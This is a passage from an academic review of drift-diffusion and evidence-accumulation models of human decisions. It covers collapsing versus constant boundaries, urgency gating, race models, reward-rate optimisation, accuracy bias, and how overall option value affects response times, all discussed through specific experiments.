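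Bhui removed the uncertainty about ratings by using displays of 100 dots, some moving left, some moving right and the rest moving at random. The numbers moving left and right came independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 7. Participants knew this distribution, and after each answer they saw how many dots had moved each way.

Participants earned 2 cents for every ten dots moving in the chosen direction in the first block of 100 trials, and 4 cents in the second. If 30 dots moved left and 20 moved right in the first block, choosing left earned 6 cents and choosing right earned 4. Mistakes therefore cost least on difficult displays, as the uncertain-difference model assumes. The analysis covered 23 Caltech students with 200 trials each. They took about four seconds on average and chose the better direction about two thirds of the time.

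Bhui fitted three models to each student:

| Boundary | Formula | Free parameters per block |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | b | 3 |
| Approximately optimal | 1/(2c(1/s² + t/a²)), with s = 7 | 3 |
| Any hyperbola | 1/(g + ht) | 4 |

Each model's free parameters include the noise and the non-decision time. Of the two collapsing boundaries, the approximately optimal one is more constrained, because the noise in a student's evidence also determines how quickly the boundary falls. The general hyperbola allows the boundary to fall at a rate that doesn't depend on the noise.

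A model with a collapsing boundary was best for 21 of the 23 students, and for 16 of those 21 the boundary was the approximately optimal one. A group analysis that allowed different students to follow different models gave a probability of 0.9965 that the approximately optimal boundary was the most common of the three.

The penalty for complexity helped the optimal formula against the general hyperbola but not against the constant boundary, which had the same number of parameters as the formula. Over the two blocks, the hyperbola had two more parameters than the other models, so it was preferred only if it made a student's 200 answers about 200 times as likely as another model did.

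All three models matched average response times and accuracy well, but the model with a constant boundary predicted more very long decisions than occurred, especially when the numbers moving left and right were similar. Among displays of equal difficulty, accuracy also fell by about one percentage point for each extra second taken. This decline is noticeable because 5% of answers took more than ten seconds.

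Bhui left out random variation in drift and starting point because including it makes a collapse hard to identify and because the fits already took thousands of hours of computing. Variable drift could explain the decline in accuracy. It is a less natural explanation for the short tail, since it makes the remaining trials end more and more slowly, but only a fit that includes it could settle the question.

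Even a perfect fit would not show that the students had valued their time correctly, because the flow cost c was fitted separately to each student. The comparison therefore tests the shape of the boundary and its link to the noise, but not its overall height. The students were also unusually well prepared for the task, as all of them were familiar with the normal distribution.

### Recording the evidence people see

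In most experiments, researchers have to infer the boundary because they can't observe the tally, but Malhotra and colleagues presented the evidence in pieces they could count. In their first experiment, 24 people guided a cartoon Pacman to a fork in a path. Arrows appeared every 200 milliseconds, pointing up or down, and people could watch as many as they liked before choosing a direction. Each correct choice earned about 2 cents. A game lasted four or five minutes, so quick decisions left time for more choices, but the wait was 10 seconds after an error and 3 seconds after a correct choice.

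In easy games, each arrow had a 70% chance of pointing towards the reward. In difficult games the chance was 50%, so the arrows were useless. In mixed games, easy and difficult trials came in random order, and nothing on the screen showed which was which. As with the financial adviser's assets, the best boundary is constant in easy games and falls in mixed ones.

The researchers knew the tally at every moment and whether the person answered or kept watching. They estimated how the probability of answering depended on the tally and the number of arrows seen, and took the boundary to be the line where answering and waiting were equally likely. To make the comparison fair, they used only the trials with informative arrows from the mixed games.

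As predicted, boundaries fell more steeply in mixed games than in easy ones, but they fell in both. On a graph of the tally against the number of arrows, they fell by about 11 degrees on average in easy games, so people required roughly one arrow less for every five they had seen. The slope was about 16 degrees steeper in mixed games, where people required roughly one arrow less for every two. For 15 of the 22 people analysed in the mixed games and 13 in the easy games, adding time improved the description enough to outweigh the penalty for the added complexity.

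The difference between the games persisted when patterns replaced the arrows, and even when a new pattern appeared every 50 milliseconds and people decided in under half a second. Malhotra and colleagues then lengthened the wait after correct answers to equal the wait after errors. This change leaves the best boundary the same but makes a poor one less harmful. The difference between the games became less consistent across people, and in the faster version it was no longer statistically clear.

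Boundaries may have fallen in the easy games because people were unsure of the best boundary and letting it fall was the safer mistake. In those games, a boundary that falls somewhat loses little reward, while one that rises loses much more. Impatience alone would also make the boundary fall, so behavior in the easy games does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Another experiment separates them better. In some trials, 90% of the patterns appeared on the side with the reward, and in others 60% did. When the two kinds are mixed, the best boundary rises slightly over time. People's boundaries fell when every trial was a 60% trial, but stayed roughly constant when the two kinds were mixed. General impatience would have made the boundary fall in both cases. People therefore adjusted in the right direction, though not far enough to produce a rising boundary.

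Heinke, Ludwig and Deakin (2025), in *Do time-dependent decision boundaries exist*, report possible signs that the decision boundary, the amount of evidence people require before answering, rises during a decision. Their participants judged the direction of moving dots at four levels of noise. The fitted boundary was higher for noisier displays, even when the levels came in random order. Heinke and colleagues suggest that people start with a low boundary and raise it if they don't reach an answer early. But they estimated how the boundary varied with noise, and have not yet fitted a model in which it rises during the decision. Viewers might instead have seen at a glance that a display was noisy and set a higher boundary from the start.

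People do not always require less evidence as time passes. In a task where a pigeon on the screen showed the tally of evidence directly, so that researchers could see it too, people's decision boundaries were nearly flat, meaning that the amount of evidence they required barely changed over time.

### Deadlines

In *The role of passing time in decision-making* (2020), Evans, Hawkins and Brown designed three experiments in which a collapsing boundary would be optimal. Deadlines encouraged a collapse most strongly and instructions to be quick did so less strongly, but making the reward rate an explicit goal did not. This suggests that people respond more readily to pressure they can feel on each trial than to an average they must work out over many trials.

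An unpredictable demand for an answer can have a similar effect. *Some task demands induce collapsing bounds* describes an experiment with moving dots in which people answered whenever they were ready on some trials and had to answer at a signal on others. Model comparisons strongly favoured a collapsing boundary. The paper's explanation is that the experiment mixed trial types and motion strengths.

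Deadlines also matter in choices between goods. In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz and colleagues (2026) compared models of such choices made under time limits. When the drift depended on the difference in value, a collapsing boundary fitted much better than a constant one. If the boundary falls but a researcher assumes it is constant, the misfit can look like evidence that people deliberately adjust their decision process to the options in front of them.

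Ritz and colleagues also checked whether their method was biased. They simulated choices from models with known boundaries and then fitted all the models to the simulated choices. The collapsing model tended to win even when the true boundary was constant, so the method did favour it, but its advantage in these simulations was much smaller than in the real data.

Deadlines make the tail of the response times harder to interpret because they cut off slow answers. If an experimenter discards late responses, the remaining times will have a short tail even with a constant boundary, which can look like a collapsing boundary unless the model accounts for the missing answers. A decline in the evidence or confidence behind the answers is then a better sign that the boundary is collapsing. Ritz and colleagues cite work by Thura and colleagues in which people answered with less and less confidence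 as a deadline approached.

### Urgency gating

Another explanation for hurried late answers is a growing sense of urgency. *Of monkeys and men* describes an urgency signal that grows with time and multiplies the evidence, while the boundary stays constant. If that evidence is the full tally, this is equivalent to a collapsing boundary, because multiplying the tally by u(t) and stopping when the product reaches b is the same as stopping when the tally reaches b/u(t). Doubling the urgency therefore halves the required evidence. No data on choices and response times could distinguish the two descriptions.

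The urgency-gating model differs because it also assumes that people quickly forget what they have seen. According to *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making*, evidence in this model fades with a time constant of less than a quarter of a second, so decisions depend almost entirely on the newest information. With a time constant of 0.2 seconds, evidence from one second ago keeps less than 1% of its original weight.

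Such forgetting removes most of the benefit of waiting. Suppose the drift and the noise are both 1, and an experimenter interrupts the viewer to ask which answer the evidence favours. With perfect memory, the viewer is right 84% of the time after one second and 98% after four. If evidence is forgotten with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, the viewer is right about 74% of the time at both points, because old evidence fades as fast as new evidence arrives.

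The models therefore predict different effects of early evidence. If the dots drift left for a moment and then move at random for a second, a viewer who accumulates evidence will still lean left, but one who follows the urgency-gating model will have almost forgotten the first movement. Winkel, Keuken and colleagues (2014), in *Early evidence affects later decisions*, varied the evidence at the start of a trial and found that it still influenced later answers. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues (2017), in *The computations that support simple decision-making*, compared the two models more broadly and also found that the diffusion model described people better.

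These findings are evidence against rapid forgetting, but they don't settle whether the boundary falls, because urgency can grow while memory stays intact. In Malhotra and colleagues' games with 90% and 60% patterns, boundaries stayed roughly constant when the two were mixed. This is a separate problem for urgency, because we would need to explain why a signal that is supposed to always grow with time stopped growing when the mixture changed.

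### Races that resemble a collapse

So far, every test for a collapse has assumed that people track the difference in evidence between the options. The preprint *Differences in Evidence Representations Give Rise to the Illusion of Collapsing Choice* argues that a race model with fixed thresholds can also produce the usual sign of a collapse, slow decisions based on a small difference.

Suppose each option has its own counter, each hint adds one to one of the counters, and the first counter to reach 5 wins. If the first five hints all favour left, the person answers with a lead of 5. If the first eight hints split evenly, the person answers after the ninth, with a lead of 1. A researcher who recorded only the lead would conclude that the lead needed to answer had fallen by one with each further hint, even though the threshold for each counter had stayed at 5.

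Zhang and colleagues recount Pike's 1968 result that the two descriptions are exactly equivalent in this simple case. They also found that, when evidence varies continuously, a diffusion model with suitable falling boundaries closely reproduced the choices and response times of a race with fixed thresholds. The two boundaries generally had to fall at different rates to match the race, but even symmetric boundaries came close when the evidence was weak.

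In a race to a fixed count, the required lead falls by one for every further arrow, or 45 degrees on Malhotra and colleagues' graph, whether the count is 5 or 10. The average decline in their easy games was only about a quarter of that angle, so a pure race does not describe most people, though some may have counted arrows. A fixed race also does not explain why the slope changed between easy and mixed games. The same people saw the same kind of arrows in both, but required less evidence as time passed when some of the trials were hopeless.

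## Do people adjust deliberation to costs, rewards and difficulty?

Someone whose boundary stays constant throughout a decision may still collect twice as much evidence as the choice justifies. To test whether people set the boundary at a sensible height, experimenters change the waits between trials, the pay or the quality of the evidence, and check whether people then require more or less evidence. People usually adjust in the direction that earns them more. They are worse at finding the best level, and when they miss it, they mostly take too long to decide.

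### Longer and shorter waits

Lengthening the wait after each answer raises the best boundary without changing the stimulus. In the earlier reward-rate example, with drift and noise both equal to 1, the best boundary is 0.65 when the rest of each trial takes 2 seconds and 1.45 when it takes 10.

*Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?* (Bogacz, Hu and colleagues, 2009) tested four predictions in two experiments. People should be slower and more accurate when the waits are longer. They should behave the same in any two blocks where the ordinary wait and the extra delay after an error add to the same total. Their fitted boundaries should match those that maximize reward rate, and their errors and decision times should lie on the optimal performance curve.

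The data from all participants supported only some of these predictions. On average, people were too slow and too accurate to maximise their reward rate. All four predictions held among the 30–50% of participants who earned the most.

The result for the top earners doesn't show that they were aiming to maximize their earnings. People earn more when their boundary is close to the best one, so selecting high earners also selects people with good boundaries, some of whom may have had a suitable level of caution from the start. The result does show that some people have boundaries close to the best one, since even the top earners could have been far too slow.

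Simen and colleagues (2009), in *Reward rate optimization in two-alternative decision making*, also varied the wait between an answer and the next stimulus. According to *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, the group average was close to the optimum when the waits were long, though people were still somewhat too cautious.

People are more likely to appear too cautious when waits are short. If the rest of the trial takes only half a second, the best boundary in the example is 0.22. Nobody can set a boundary below zero, so there is far more room to set it too high than too low. *Optimal or not; depends on the task* therefore used a task that rewarded caution more, with extra delays after errors but not after correct answers. It concludes that whether people look optimal depends on the task.

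In many such experiments, people make as many decisions as they can in a fixed period. The fixed period doesn't seem to be essential. Taylor, Brown and Evans (2025), in *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate*, found that people did at least as well under equivalent conditions with a fixed number of trials.

### What practice changes

Most laboratory participants have about an hour to find a good boundary. In *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, Balci, Simen and colleagues (2010) had 17 people judge the direction of moving dots in 13 to 15 daily one-hour sessions. Each correct answer earned 2 cents, and errors carried no penalty except the time they took. The wait before the next stimulus averaged one second.

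Participants saw moving dots in five-minute blocks, with the share of dots moving together fixed within each block at 0, 4, 8, 16 or 32%. They settled on a single boundary for all levels, although they could have chosen a different one for each. That boundary was close to the best one for most of the levels, and with practice their performance on the clearer displays became nearly optimal.

They lost very little reward by using one boundary throughout, and the reward-rate example shows why. In this table, the noise is 1, the rest of each trial takes 2 seconds, and the person always uses the boundary that is best for a drift of 1.

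| Drift δ | Best boundary | Reward rate lost by using 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.65 | None |
| 2 | 0.67 | Under 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.6% |

Using a single boundary loses much money only on the hopeless problem. On the others, estimating the strength of the motion and choosing a boundary to match would earn almost no extra money and might not be worth the effort.

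*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* also concludes from its review of the wider literature that many subjects come close to the optimum after extensive training. However, *Of monkeys and men* points out that these studies fitted models with constant boundaries, so they didn't compare people with the best changing boundary. That comparison would probably give much the same result, because Boehm and colleagues found that a good constant boundary performs only slightly worse than the best changing one.

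### The bias towards accuracy

Before they have practised, people usually collect more evidence than would maximise their earnings. Perhaps they dislike being wrong, whatever it costs. Balci and colleagues represent this with a person who treats every error as if it cost q correct answers, although the experimenter charges nothing for it. With E as the error rate, T as the mean decision time and D as the rest of the trial, this person maximises

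(1 - E - qE)/(T + D).

The optimal performance curve then becomes

T/D = (1 + q) / [(1/E - q/(1 - E))/ln((1 - E)/E) + (1 - q)/(1 - 2E)].

| Error rate | Best T/D, q = 0 | Best T/D, q = 0.5 | Best T/D, q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 21% | 31% |
| 10% | 17% | 30% | 49% |
| 20% | 19% | 38% | 74% |
| 30% | 16% | 35% | 89% |
| 40% | 9% | 23% | 97% |

A dislike of errors lengthens decisions most when the problem is hard, but it needn't reduce earnings much. With a drift of 1 and D at 2 seconds, a person with q = 0.5 would raise the boundary from 0.65 to 0.94. They would be right 87% of the time instead of 79% and earn only 2.6% less, a difference they would have trouble noticing from their own score.

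Fitting q separately for each person matches the data better than the original curve does. This alone is weak evidence that people value accuracy, because anything else that makes them slow can also affect the fitted q.

The best boundary depends on how long the waits are, and people judge intervals of a second or two imprecisely. If they are unsure where the best boundary lies, they should err towards a higher one, because the reward rate falls more steeply below the optimum than above it. In the example, setting the boundary 0.5 too low reduces the reward rate by 14%, while setting it 0.5 too high reduces it by 7%.

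Zacksenhouse and colleagues proposed a more pessimistic rule, in which people choose the boundary that gives the highest reward rate in the worst case. For example, a person who knows only that the rest of the trial lasts between one and three seconds would plan for three, because the reward rate is lowest then, and use a boundary of 0.84 instead of 0.65. According to Balci and colleagues, a rule of this type fitted the data from Bogacz's experiments better than the optimal performance curve did.

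Balci's group measured participants' timing separately. Participants learned how long a blue square took to turn magenta (1, 2, 4 or 8 seconds, depending on the session) and then tried to reproduce the interval. They had to read out digits that appeared at random moments, which made counting hard. Balci and colleagues conclude that a bias towards accuracy dominated early performance but shrank greatly with practice, and that the remaining discrepancy could be explained if participants sensibly allowed for their uncertain timing.

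The early bias toward accuracy looks more like a habit that people bring to a new task, perhaps because tests and instructions usually stress getting the answer right. If it came from a fixed amount of satisfaction in being right, there would be no obvious reason for it to fade over three weeks. Balci's participants also heard a tone after every correct answer, but they got no signal when a slow answer lost them the chance to give another.

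When people aren't paid for correct answers, researchers have to assume a value for accuracy before they can calculate a reward rate. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, for example, assumes that being right gave people an internal reward of one unit.

When experimenters do set the rewards and penalties, people respond to both. *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control* reports that larger penalties raised the fitted boundary, while larger rewards lowered it and strengthened the drift. Being less careful when the reward for a correct answer is larger is consistent with the formula above, where q is the penalty divided by the reward. Doubling the reward therefore has the same effect on the boundary as halving the penalty.

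### Seeing where people stop

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer the boundary from many answers. Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026), in *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, showed participants the running tally of evidence on a screen. A pigeon starts in the middle and takes a random step every 200 milliseconds, with a slight bias towards one of two piles of seeds, on the left and right. The participant presses a key to predict which pile it will reach. The pigeon's distance from the middle when the participant decides is the boundary for that trial.

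People need time to press the key, and the pigeon keeps moving while they do. The researchers estimated this delay, usually one or two steps, by finding the lag at which the pigeon's position best agreed with the person's choices. They then measured the boundary as a fraction of the distance from the middle of the screen to its edge.

Three groups of 60 people took part online. Each block of trials lasted 600 steps, so answering sooner left time for more trials. In the first group, the quality of the evidence stayed the same within each block, and the pay changed between blocks.

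| Block | Correct answer | Error | Boundary that earns the most | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 1 coin | Costs nothing | Low | Used a lower boundary than in block 2 |
| 2 | Gains 1 coin | Costs 4 coins | About 0.4, with little loss over a wide range | Raised the boundary by 0.08 (median) |
| 3 | Gains 1 coin | Costs 30 steps | Hardly matters | Made no clear change |

In the second block, the penalty for an error was four coins (q = 4), so people had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and a pure guess lost 1.5 coins on average. The best policy in the plain drift-diffusion model is more accurate than that, with an error rate below 8% however weak the evidence.

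Everyone did the blocks in the same order, so practice could have contributed to the rise between the first two. That seems unlikely, since practice made Balci's participants less cautious. People with high boundaries in one block also tended to have high boundaries in the next, with a correlation of 0.68 between the first two blocks and 0.63 between the last two.

The boundary hardly moved during a decision. In the second block, it fell by a median of 0.01 standard deviations per step after the first two steps. Very quick answers came at low boundaries, which suggests that some people occasionally guessed. Otherwise, the boundary varied from trial to trial about as much as measurement error alone would produce if people had used a fixed boundary.

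The display makes a fixed boundary unusually easy to use, because participants can pick a spot on the screen and wait for the pigeon to reach it. They can't do this when judging moving dots, where they have only their own sense of the evidence. The experiment is therefore a good test of how people choose a stopping point, though it gives little evidence about whether they could keep to one without seeing the tally.

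For the second group, the quality of the evidence changed. Quality here means how strongly a pigeon tended towards its pile, relative to the size of its random steps. In some blocks it was the same for every pigeon, and in others it varied at random from trial to trial. In the constant blocks, people generally required the pigeon to go further when the evidence was weaker. This is sensible, because a pigeon that wanders more or drifts less can easily end up some way from the middle by chance.

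When the quality varied at random, people used about the same boundary on easy and hard trials, close to the one that suited easy trials. People who cannot tell in advance which kind of trial is coming have to start both kinds with the same boundary, but they could still change it during the trial, as the people in Malhotra's games did when some of the trials were hopeless. Kalburge and colleagues inferred that their participants did not tend to use collapsing boundaries here. The reviewers for *eLife* disagreed, because the analysis compared boundaries between easy and hard trials, and a boundary that fell equally on both would show no difference.

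When difficulty was constant within a block, people adjusted to it in the pigeon task but not in Balci's dot task. It may be easier to see how erratically a pigeon moves than to judge the strength of the dots' motion. The incentives to adjust may also have differed, because the loss from using one boundary for every problem depends on the mix of problems.

### Changes during a decision

For the third group, the quality of the evidence changed partway through a trial. An on-screen timer counted down to the change, and all changes within a block went in the same direction, so people knew when the change would come and whether the evidence would get better or worse. The researchers based the timing on each person's typical response time, so that people would make roughly half their decisions before the change.

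If the evidence is about to improve, a person who is still undecided should generally raise the boundary once it does, because each further step will be more informative. If the evidence is about to get worse, someone with a high boundary should lower it rather than wait through a long run of weak evidence, but someone with a very low boundary was answering so quickly that a few more steps would still help.

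When the evidence changed during a trial, people's boundaries were higher afterwards if it had improved than if it had got worse. Late decisions in blocks without a change did not show this difference, so it was not simply due to people treating strong and weak evidence differently late in a trial. According to the reviewers, this is the first confirmation of Barendregt and colleagues' prediction that people should change the boundary within a trial.

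Kalburge and colleagues also calculated which change would have increased each person's reward rate. The changes people made were correlated with the profitable ones, at 0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it got worse. These correlations are weaker support than the difference between the two conditions, because measurement error can produce them. If chance makes the estimate of someone's early boundary too low, they will appear both to have needed to raise it and to have raised it, which produces a positive correlation even if no one changed their boundary. The reviewers called the data very noisy and asked whether individual changes were larger than the measurement error.

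The reviewers raised another problem with the measurements. When correcting their estimates, the researchers assumed that people answer the first time the pigeon reaches the boundary. But a participant might let it pass the boundary and come back, or respond to its last few steps and ignore its position. The pigeon's whole path was recorded, so further analysis could test both possibilities. Overall, the reviewers called the method an important advance and found the results for changes in pay especially convincing, but they asked for a closer comparison with ideal performance.

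Kalburge and colleagues describe their participants as "satisficing", meaning that they settled for an option that was good enough. The pay may have encouraged this. They write in one place that bonuses were proportional to the coins earned, and in another that participants got a dollar for each block in which they earned at least 80% of what an ideal player would. Under the second rule, participants would have had no reason to aim higher than 80%. In the reward-rate example with two-second waits, any boundary from about 0.1 to 1.7 would earn the dollar, although the best one is 0.65.

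### Too long on choices that hardly matter

A person whose decision boundary is reasonable on average can still divide time badly between choices. When two goods are close in value, they are harder to tell apart, but choosing the worse one loses less. Oud and colleagues (2016) argue in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making* that people spend too much time on such choices and too little on those with more at stake.

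In experiments by Oud and colleagues, people did not respond to incentives to spend time on the choices with larger differences in reward. When the researchers cut people off for taking too long over a decision, people used their time better, which the researchers take as evidence that the original allocation was inefficient.

A time limit can help, for example, a person with a boundary of 1, noise of 1 and two seconds of waiting around each choice. Half the pairs this person sees differ in value by 2 and have a drift of 2. The other half are equally good and have a drift of 0. The person deliberates for an average of 0.48 seconds over the pairs that differ and 1 second over the equal pairs, so two thirds of all deliberation goes on choices where there is nothing to gain.

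Now suppose the experimenter interrupts after one second and the person chooses whichever option is ahead.

| Rule | Accuracy when the options differ | Mean decision time, all pairs | Value gained per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary of 1, no limit | 98% | 0.74 seconds | 0.358 |
| Boundary of 1, limit of one second | 97% | 0.58 seconds | 0.376 |
| Boundary of 0.56, no limit | 90% | 0.27 seconds | 0.398 |

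(The value gained is the extra value of the better option, counted whenever the person chooses it.)

The limit increases the gain by about 5%, even though the person makes slightly more mistakes. Most of the interrupted decisions are between equal options, so it doesn't matter which one the person picks.

But the last row shows that the person would do even better by lowering the boundary for every pair. A time limit helps anyone who is too cautious in general, so improvement under one does not by itself show that people divide their time badly *between* choices. The failure to respond to incentives is better evidence for that, because it concerns how people shift time from one kind of problem to another.

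### Could the extra time be reasonable?

Slowness on close pairs is not irrational in itself, since even a person who follows the best rule in the uncertain-difference model takes longer over them. *The Allocation of Time in Decision-Making* (Chabris et al., 2009) similarly interpreted decision times as the result of weighing costs against benefits.

Hausfeld and Resnjanskij (2018), in *Risky Decisions and the Opportunity Cost of Time*, make a similar argument, partly in response to earlier work by Krajbich, Oud and Fehr. They varied how much people could earn by spending their time on something else. People made more errors when their time was more valuable. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij explain this as a rational decision to accept lower quality. They add that neither long deliberation over small stakes nor a higher error rate among slow decisions shows that people are behaving irrationally.

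They are right about both patterns, since the drift-diffusion model produces them at any constant boundary. But the reply doesn't account for Oud's results. A person who already follows the best rule cannot gain from a time limit, because they could have stopped at that point anyway. Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's experiment shows that people respond to the cost of time in the right direction, but they could still be stopping too late at every cost.

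Ratings measure value imperfectly, so two snacks with equal ratings may not be equally attractive to a person on the day. The person may therefore be using some of the time that looks wasted to detect a real difference in value. This objection is weaker when the experimenter fixes the payoffs.

People might also value choosing correctly even when the options are nearly equal, which would make the stakes on a close pair larger than the experimenter thinks. Suppose being right is worth 5 units to someone on top of the payoff. A choice with 1 unit at stake is then worth 6 to them, and one with 10 at stake is worth 15. They would have good reason to spend longer on the small choice than its payoff suggests, and a time limit that raises their earnings could leave them less satisfied.

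Someone who values accuracy as well as money should still respond when the stakes rise on some choices, but less strongly than someone who cares only about money. A taste for accuracy could explain a complete lack of response only if it far outweighed the payments. Melnikoff, Barrett and Cohen suggest a related motive, that people try to maximise the rate at which they gain both information and rewards. Their model reproduces patterns of excessive deliberation that the alternatives they tested do not. This motive would explain why people keep examining a question after the answer is no longer worth much, but an experimenter would need to vary information and reward separately to distinguish curiosity from a dislike of errors.

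It is easier to test whether people recognise that little is at stake, because an experimenter can tell them. Olschewski and colleagues did something close to this in experiments with risky lotteries, where people deliberated too long if they knew nothing beforehand about the difference in utility between the options. The researchers conclude that people can be too eager to get the most out of a single choice, and so neglect what else they could be doing.

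People seem to make too little use of the fact that a long wait is a sign that there is little to gain. The best rule takes this into account, and it already allows for people not knowing how close the lotteries are, so that ignorance alone does not explain their behavior.

This need not conflict with Bhui's moving-dots experiment, where collapsing boundaries described most students best. That result concerned the boundary's shape, not its height, and the students would have learned from the feedback after every answer how little their slow decisions were worth. People choosing between lotteries or insurance plans rarely get such feedback. Dzionara and Witzig (2024), in *Behavioral Time Choices in Speed-Accuracy Trade-offs*, note that there is still little evidence on how people trade speed against quality in these slower economic decisions.

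## Which findings do not fit accumulation driven by value differences alone?

People usually choose faster between snacks rated 8 and 9 than between snacks rated 1 and 2, and they tend to choose whichever option they look at for longer. The simplest value-based models can't explain either finding, because their drift depends only on the difference in value between the options. That difference is the same for both pairs and doesn't change with where the person looks.

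These failures concern what drives the accumulation of evidence. Other findings cast doubt on whether people accumulate evidence at all, and on whether researchers can trust the drift and boundary estimates they get from fitting accumulation models.

### Good pairs and poor pairs

Experimenters can hold a difference constant more easily with brightness than with snacks. Teodorescu, Moran and Usher (2015), in *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute*, asked people which of two flickering grey patches was brighter. They measured brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 was the screen's maximum, and analysed 1,200 trials from each of seven people.

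| Condition | Average brightness | Mean time of correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.95 seconds | 86% |
| Brighter, same difference | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.87 seconds | 77% |
| Brighter, same ratio | 0.6 and 0.45 | 0.83 seconds | 86% |

People would have performed equally well in the first two conditions if only the difference in brightness mattered, and equally well in the baseline and last conditions if only the ratio mattered. Accuracy was consistent with the ratio prediction, but response times were consistent with neither. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where every trial began at the baseline brightness for a tenth of a second, so a brighter flash at the start was not the cause.

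Perceived brightness grows roughly with the square root of physical brightness, so the gap between 0.6 and 0.5 looks about a fifth smaller than the gap between 0.4 and 0.3. This smaller perceived gap would weaken the drift and explain the extra errors, but it cannot explain the faster answers, because weaker drift makes answers slower.

In the two boosted conditions, people took longer to choose between patches with average brightness 0.6 and 0.5 than between patches with 0.6 and 0.45. A race between independent accumulators predicts the opposite, since it predicts faster answers for brighter pairs. The brighter patch has the same average in both conditions, and a stronger rival should end some races sooner. People were slower instead, so the evidence for one patch must somehow count against the other.

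### Growing noise or competing accumulators

Teodorescu and colleagues found two models that reproduce the whole pattern. One is a drift-diffusion model in which the noise grows with brightness. If the drift and the boundary are both 1, raising the noise variance σ² from 1 to 2 reduces the mean decision time from 0.76 to 0.46 seconds and accuracy from 88% to 73%. For two identical options, where the drift is 0, the mean time falls from 1 second to 0.5.

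The other is the leaky competing accumulator. Each option has its own accumulator, which gradually loses the evidence it has gathered and suppresses the other in proportion to its own activity. The person chooses x when its accumulator reaches a threshold h. If S is the sum of the two activities and D is x's lead over y, then x's activity is (S + D)/2, so the person chooses x when

D = 2h - S.

Better options raise the sum, so a smaller lead is enough for a choice. With h = 1, the person needs a lead of 1 when the sum is 1, but only 0.6 when the sum is 1.4. A researcher who tracked only the lead would see a lower boundary for better pairs, even though the person hasn't decided to be less careful.

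These explanations are hard to reconcile. The best-fitting diffusion model relies entirely on growing noise, while the best-fitting competition model does not rely on it at all, so a researcher's conclusion about noise depends on which model they started with.

Pairs of identical options avoid the problem of perceived differences, because a difference of zero stays zero however perception compresses the scale. In *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making*, Pirrone, Wen and Li (2018) showed 21 people pairs of dot arrays, some with equal numbers of dots. People answered about 3 milliseconds faster for each extra dot per array, or roughly 70 milliseconds faster for two arrays of 36 than for two of 12. In an earlier experiment, Pirrone and another group found the same effect with equal options in humans and in monkeys choosing between juices.

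In one session, participants earned a fixed sum for each correct answer about which array had more dots. In another, they were paid one yuan per thousand dots in the arrays they chose. The numbers of dots had similar effects in both sessions. This is a problem for any explanation based on what people lose by delaying a reward, because the number of dots didn't affect pay in the fixed-sum session.

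Tajima's theory of a series of choices predicts that people will choose faster in blocks where rewards are generally high. Pirrone and colleagues also varied the general level of reward between blocks and found no effect, but they warn that the difference in pay may have been too small to matter and that people may already have been answering as fast as they could.

### Does speed cost accuracy?

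Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *High-value decisions are fast and accurate, inconsistent with diminishing value sensitivity*, found that choices between good options were more accurate, although more noise should make them less accurate. Their three experiments used snacks, abstract pictures and coloured squares whose point values people had learned. Both options in a pair came from the same third of the value range. In the experiment with squares, the three ranges differed only in their overall level, so uneven use of a rating scale cannot explain the result.

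Choices between high-value options were faster in all three experiments. After allowing for the difference in value, accuracy also rose with overall value for pictures and squares, though not clearly for snacks. Fitted drift was generally stronger for higher-value pairs, as if people could tell good options apart more easily.

Shevlin and colleagues also told people before some blocks how valuable the options would be. This slowed them down on the most valuable pairs relative to middling ones, although the effect was statistically clear only for pictures. If people hurry over good options because either would do, the warning should have made them hurry more. Pirrone and Tsetsos objected that valuable options might increase motivation rather than sensitivity to value, and that the design could have cued this. In *Reply to Pirrone and Tsetsos*, Shevlin, Smith and colleagues (2022) agree that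 judging values and deciding between them are distinct processes, but maintain that people discriminate better between valuable options.

A larger comparison supports the finding that people choose faster when the options' overall value is higher, but it does not support a general effect on accuracy. Pirrone, Sala and Evans (2025), in *High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy*, reanalysed 40 datasets. Response times fell by about 3% for each standard deviation increase in overall value. The effect was absent for numbers and gambles, and strongest for learned values and preferences. In Krajbich's snack data, the fall was about 6%, with no clear change in accuracy.

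Only judgments of brightness became reliably less accurate. There, one standard deviation of overall brightness would reduce an accuracy of 80% to about 76%. Noise that grows with the stimulus is therefore a good candidate for brightness but a poor general theory of preference. Better discrimination cannot be the whole story either, because people also choose faster between equal options, where there is no difference to detect. (This argument is strongest for learned values, since two snacks with the same rating may still differ.)

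In the simulations that accompany this reanalysis, a leaky competing accumulator usually becomes less accurate as overall value rises. If its thresholds also fall during the decision, it can become more accurate while still getting faster. The model could therefore account for both results, but it explains little until researchers can predict which tasks should produce each one.

### Is waiting more costly when the options are good?

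Perhaps people decide faster between good options because they discount delayed rewards and so have more to lose by waiting. Steverson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards*, compare this with a cost that depends only on time, under which making both options equally better leaves the best stopping rule unchanged. Suppose both options improve by a known amount α, and let m be the expected value of the chosen option before the improvement. If waiting multiplies the reward by a discount factor D(t), which falls with time, the person maximises

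average of D(t)m + α × average of D(t).

A larger α now makes early stopping more attractive. Steverson and colleagues prove that, for any discount factor that falls with time, raising α never makes the person decide later.

In one experiment, eighty people chose between lotteries that paid 5 dollars, 20 dollars or a snack. In the high-value condition, the experimenters moved 20 percentage points of probability from the 5-dollar prize to the 20-dollar prize in both lotteries. If people maximise expected utility, this adds the same amount to each lottery's expected utility, whatever their utility function over money, so the difference between the lotteries is unchanged.

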